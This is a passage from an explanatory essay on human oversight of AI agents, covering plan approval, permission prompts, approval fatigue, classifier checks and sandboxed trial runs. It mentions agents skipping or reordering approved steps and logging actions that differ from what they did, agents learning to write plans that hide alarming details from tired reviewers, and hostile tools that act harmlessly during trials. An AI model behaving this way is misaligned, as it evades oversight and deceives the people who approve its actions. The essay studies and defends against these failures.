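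Checking individual actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. Letting people intervene during execution raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. They could see the itinerary, which did not exist when the agent wrote its plan. But across all six tasks, neither involvement in planning nor involvement in execution reliably improved the results, and both made the work more demanding.

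None of the plans had branches, so the study tests only how people judge actions, which is the simplest part of reviewing a conditional plan. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and current models make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier for a reviewer to see. The three flawed plans were for the three tasks that people considered riskiest, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of faults and risk. Risk probably does not explain the misplaced trust, since people generally trusted plans less when a task seemed risky.

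### One dangerous command among routine ones

People also miss dangers when they approve one action at a time. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

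Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but it may also arise because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth one. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

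The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they had no code of their own to lose. Someone guarding a company's customer database might read more closely. But the commands were obviously dangerous to anyone who read them, unlike a harmful branch in a plausible plan. The comparison also omits false alarms, so it does not show how often the classifier would interrupt harmless work. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to support making auto mode the default.

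The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may work on different tasks.

A reviewer of a conditional plan makes one decision instead of fifty, which should reduce this kind of fatigue. But a 200-line plan is also a long series of mostly routine items, and the reviewer's attention might decline from the first line to the last, much as it did from the first prompt to the fiftieth. The experiment did not test this.

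### What a rejected plan means

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them and form opinions about them. Users who rarely reject permission requests are not necessarily careless, because most commands are safe.

Those opinions may have little to do with danger. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described planning as a negotiation with the agent. The developers asked why it had proposed two classes instead of one, or why it had arranged the folders as it did, and revised the plan until they liked the design. Rejecting a draft is a normal way to ask for another here, so a developer could reject three drafts of the invoice plan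 over the wording of the notification and then approve a fourth that still contained the bank-details branch.

Suppose users reject 39% of plans for reasons unrelated to danger. Then 61% of the plans with a dangerous branch get through on the first attempt. If the agent revises each rejected plan but keeps the branch, 94% get through within three attempts.

Many people also avoid step-by-step approval. In the usage data, about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. A policy that requires approval for every action may therefore produce less review than its author intended.

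### How approval wears reviewers down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who hand over their work practice it less, so they become worse at judging it. They also lose track of what the system is doing, but still have to step in on the rare occasions when it fails. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

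They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired reviewers accept any fluent plan, the agent learns to write plans that are easy to skim. It could learn to leave out the details that would have made an alert reviewer hesitate. This can happen without bad intent from anyone if training treats approval as proof of quality.

Much of the position paper's evidence comes from other uses of automation, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence from software projects in *Habituation at the Gate*. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents, completing 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines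 fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The reviewers might have approved more of the agents' code because they had learned that it was good. Yu and colleagues cannot rule this out, because the agents received updates during that year and the study had no measure of code quality. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against improving code as the cause of the increase. But each reviewer's experience also grows with time, so the two are hard to separate. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

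The median wait for a reviewer's response also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The researchers think this reflects longer queues rather than closer reading. This is plausible because the reviewers who became more approving also cut back most on comments, but nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

One response is to let software handle most requests so that people can concentrate on the rest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets three hundred and has started clicking "approve" by habit. The second reviewer sees more of what the agent does but may stop fewer dangerous actions. For a rough calculation based on the testers' results, suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions when requests are rare and 5% when they are constant. A filter that forwards only a few requests then stops more harm than forwarding everything,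 provided those few include at least 30% of the dangerous actions.

That calculation leaves out any harm the filter blocks by itself. It also assumes that the number of requests caused the testers' decline. Even so, the threshold is low enough that a fairly crude filter might pass it.

Mitchell and colleagues accept automatic checks as a supplement to human review when the property being checked requires no judgment. In the invoice plan, software can check that the amount is within 5% of the purchase order, while a person decides whether 5% is reasonable. But reviewers get less practice as the software handles more. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without the agent, take breaks, and share long shifts.

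They also suggest planting known errors to test the reviewer, which resembles what Anthropic did. A few tests can reveal a serious problem, because a reviewer who catches nine faults in ten would miss two planted faults in a row only one time in a hundred. One risk is that a manager could use the results to judge employees instead of improving the review process.

People may also adapt to agents, as they learned to use search engines sensibly. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a complicated task. The testers' results partly support them, since more prompts within a session went with worse judgment, but a single session is too short to show what people learn over months.

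### When to interrupt a long task

If a reviewer can answer only a few questions, the agent has to choose when to ask them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use commercial agents that normally ask for confirmation only at the end. Seven disliked confirming so late, because when the result was wrong they had to search the whole history for the mistake, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while it redid everything from that point.

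The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time if the user has verified step *i* and next checks at step *j*. With the same times for every step, it is

T(i, j) = c + P₀V(j) + Σₘ Pₘ[(m − i)d + k + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)].

Here c is the time to confirm a result, d the time to inspect one step, k the time to explain the correction, and r the time to redo one step. P₀ is the chance that all the steps since the last check are correct, and Pₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step m. V(x) is the shortest expected time to finish the task from a verified step x. A program works backward from the end of the task to find the best place for each check.

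If each step succeeds 90% of the time, an agent has a 59% chance of completing five steps correctly and a 35% chance of completing ten. Checking after the fifth step takes some time, but it can prevent the agent from building five more steps on a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people and simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With checks placed by the formula, tasks took an average of 229 seconds, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The checks cut completion time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

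The formula assumes that the user recognizes a mistake whenever there is one. That was reasonable in this experiment, because six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake and people had good reason to look for it. But Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many harmless ones, and most missed it. So the study shows where a check saves time, but it doesn't measure how often a person checking real work would catch a rare problem.

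The formula also measures every loss by the time needed to fix it. Replacing a wrong item in a shopping cart takes a few seconds, but the company cannot fix a $40,000 payment to a thief by redoing it. The researchers suggest adding other kinds of loss to the formula and requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

People may be poor judges of when to check an agent's work. Participants expected easy tasks such as shopping to need fewer checks, but the agents often failed at them. A reviewer might likewise want to skip questions about routine invoices, even though that part of the plan could pay the same bill twice.

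### Whether the agent keeps to the approved plan

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits on what it could do, drafted plans with it, and divided the work into small tasks. Afterward they reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never read its reasoning as it went along. This may be sensible for small tasks that finish quickly.

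They relied on shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least about. Many also treated the approved plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One developer said he looked at the plan and the final result and didn't care what happened in between.

The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, so developers elsewhere may have different habits. But assuming that agents keep to their plans is risky, because the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often skipped or reordered their declared steps.

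Other experiments found smaller departures that a check of the order would miss. When Zhou and colleagues watched people use commercial agents, the most common error was a mismatch between the action in the agent's log and the action on the screen. In one case, the log recorded a click on July 4 as a trip's start date, but the screen showed July 9. Someone comparing the log with the approved plan would have found no difference.

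In the study by He and colleagues, the agent produced the right result for only 66.7% of the plans with the highest rating. One reason, as the Japan trip shows, is that a step such as "select a suitable itinerary" leaves a choice to the agent, which can choose badly while still following the plan as written. Conditional plans have the same weakness wherever a trigger or a value needs judgment.

Even when software enforces the approved plan, the reviewer needs a record of what the agent observed at each trigger, preferably with the original screenshot or document, to check whether the agent took the right branch.

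### What the reviewer sees before approving

Approval screens differ in how much of the agent's behavior they show. Some make the plan easier to read. Zhou and colleagues describe two systems, Magentic-UI and Cocoa, that let the user revise the plan rather than only accept or refuse it. Magentic-UI lets users reject a plan, approve particular steps or pause the agent. In Cocoa, a researcher and an agent plan and carry out work together in a shared notebook.

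Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *AgentClick*, built a similar screen for agents that normally run in a text terminal. In their example, an agent planning to train an image classifier first asked which software framework to use, without showing the later steps. Their screen instead displayed the whole plan as cards, one per step, labeled by type. The user could add instructions to later steps, such as saving the model every ten rounds of training.

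For an invoice plan, such labels could help a reviewer find the payments among the routine steps. But the cards have places for a step's description and constraints and none for its trigger, so a branch would have to go in the description. The developers demonstrated the screen with worked examples and did not test whether it helps people find faults. Easy editing could also make a sound plan worse, as it did in the experiment by He and colleagues. In a conditional plan, moving a card might change which trigger the agent tests first.

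Coding agents already submit small conditional plans as shell commands. In "make clean && make", the second part runs only if the first succeeds. The user sees this text, but most of the logic is in a separate file that the command reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the command deletes only temporary build files in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another because that file is different. The approval request is identical in both cases.

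Longer scripts pose a similar problem. When an agent asks to run a Python program, the request may contain only the file's name, and the file can have any number of branches. Many of the rules that Claude Code users write to avoid prompts allow every Python program, so no request appears at all, although auto mode ignores such broad rules. AgentClick's code review screen, by contrast, shows an explanation of the command, the files it affects and the proposed changes to them.

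*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes a stricter arrangement for an agent system in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Operators can see the complete plan first and approve, edit or reject individual steps. The agent may read data without asking, but every step that controls the machine needs a person's approval.

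In one example, an operator asked the agent to look up the range of certain magnet positions over three days, then write a script that would move the magnets through that range and measure the beam. The agent wrote its plan before looking up the range, so nobody could have reviewed the finished script at that point. Once the script is written, the system can pause again and show it to the operator with the real numbers filled in. Hellert and colleagues report that the measurement worked and that an expert would have needed several hours to prepare it. They did not test whether operators notice mistakes in a plan or a script.

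A third approach is to show what a command does when it runs. Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project without internet access. It records which files the command changes, whether it reads passwords and whether it tries to contact another computer. It condenses the raw record, about 62 KB, into a report that is typically less than 1 KB. A language model then compares the report with the user's request and either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state.

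The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command:

| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | none |
| Model reads the conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Model also predicts the effects from the files | 3.9% | 61.8% |
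| Model also sees the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the model also blocked most of the harmless tasks because it was uncertain. Observing the real effects let it distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones. On a second benchmark with more varied dangers, Caper reduced harmful outcomes to 6.7%, compared with 14.8% for the best existing system.

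That existing system was Claude Code's auto mode. When the danger was hidden in a tool, harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks, compared with 6.9% after Wu and colleagues replaced the built-in check with theirs. Both checks used a GPT model, so the result doesn't measure auto mode with Anthropic's own classifier. But it suggests that the 89% from Anthropic's experiment applies to commands whose text reveals the danger and may not apply to others.

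The approver in these tests was a model, and a person might make better or worse use of the same short report. A more basic problem for conditional plans is that a trial run follows only one path, so it doesn't test the other branches. Trying the invoice plan on an ordinary $10,000 invoice would show an ordinary payment. To test the bank-details branch, the company would need a trial with a large invoice and a forged notice, perhaps taken from a model checker's counterexample. It would also need a simulated bank, because restoring the computer's files does not bring back money that has left the account. A hostile tool could also detect the trial and act harmlessly until the real run.

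### Approving every branch or asking again

For the invoice plan, the reviewer can approve all four branches in advance, or approve the two amount rules and have the agent ask again before it pays a new account. None of these studies compared the two arrangements directly, but their results suggest how each would fail.

If a reviewer approves a plan in advance and misses the flaw in its bank-details branch, the agent will pay every forged notice that reaches it. If the agent instead asks about each notice, the reviewer has another chance to spot the fraud each time. Even someone who catches only 17% of forgeries has an 84% chance of catching at least one of ten, and can then correct the plan. This figure assumes that each decision is independent, which is optimistic, since a reviewer who believes one forged notice may well believe the next from the same thief. The company would also have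 lost any payments approved before the reviewer caught a forgery.

Asking again would add only about one question per thousand invoices, which would hardly tire the reviewer. If the agent asked about every invoice, the reviewer would tire and, after approving hundreds of ordinary payments, might approve the forged one too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a general move toward asking people about only some actions. Microsoft, for example, has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people.

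But even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so asking rarely is not enough by itself. A button labeled "approve" lets the reviewer agree without checking anything. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see the agent's. For a notice changing a supplier's bank details, the reviewer could phone the supplier on a number already on file and type in the account number they hear. Software would pay only if it matched the number on the notice. Amazon's agent platform has a suitable mechanism, "return of control", which lets a person change an action's details before it runs.

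The company should require such a confirmation before any payment to an unconfirmed account, whichever branch the agent takes. To do this, it needs a separate list of confirmed accounts, because an earlier forgery may have changed the account on file.

An attacker could try to exhaust the reviewer by sending many false notices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. Under advance approval, the attacker doesn't need these tactics because nobody is checking the notices. If the system asks the reviewer each time, a sudden increase in questions is a warning. For example, after the third notice in a day, the system could stop asking and hold all changes of bank details until someone has investigated.

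Approving a branch in advance still makes sense when its mistakes are small or reversible. If the agent pays a $10,300 invoice and notifies the reviewer, the company can recover an unjustified $300 from a supplier it knows. Asking about each such invoice would use up attention that the rare cases need. Advance approval also avoids delay. A payment that needs an answer may wait overnight, so the plan should specify what happens in the meantime. Osprey saves a paused task's state and resumes the task after approval. An invoice system that does the same should recheck its triggers before paying.
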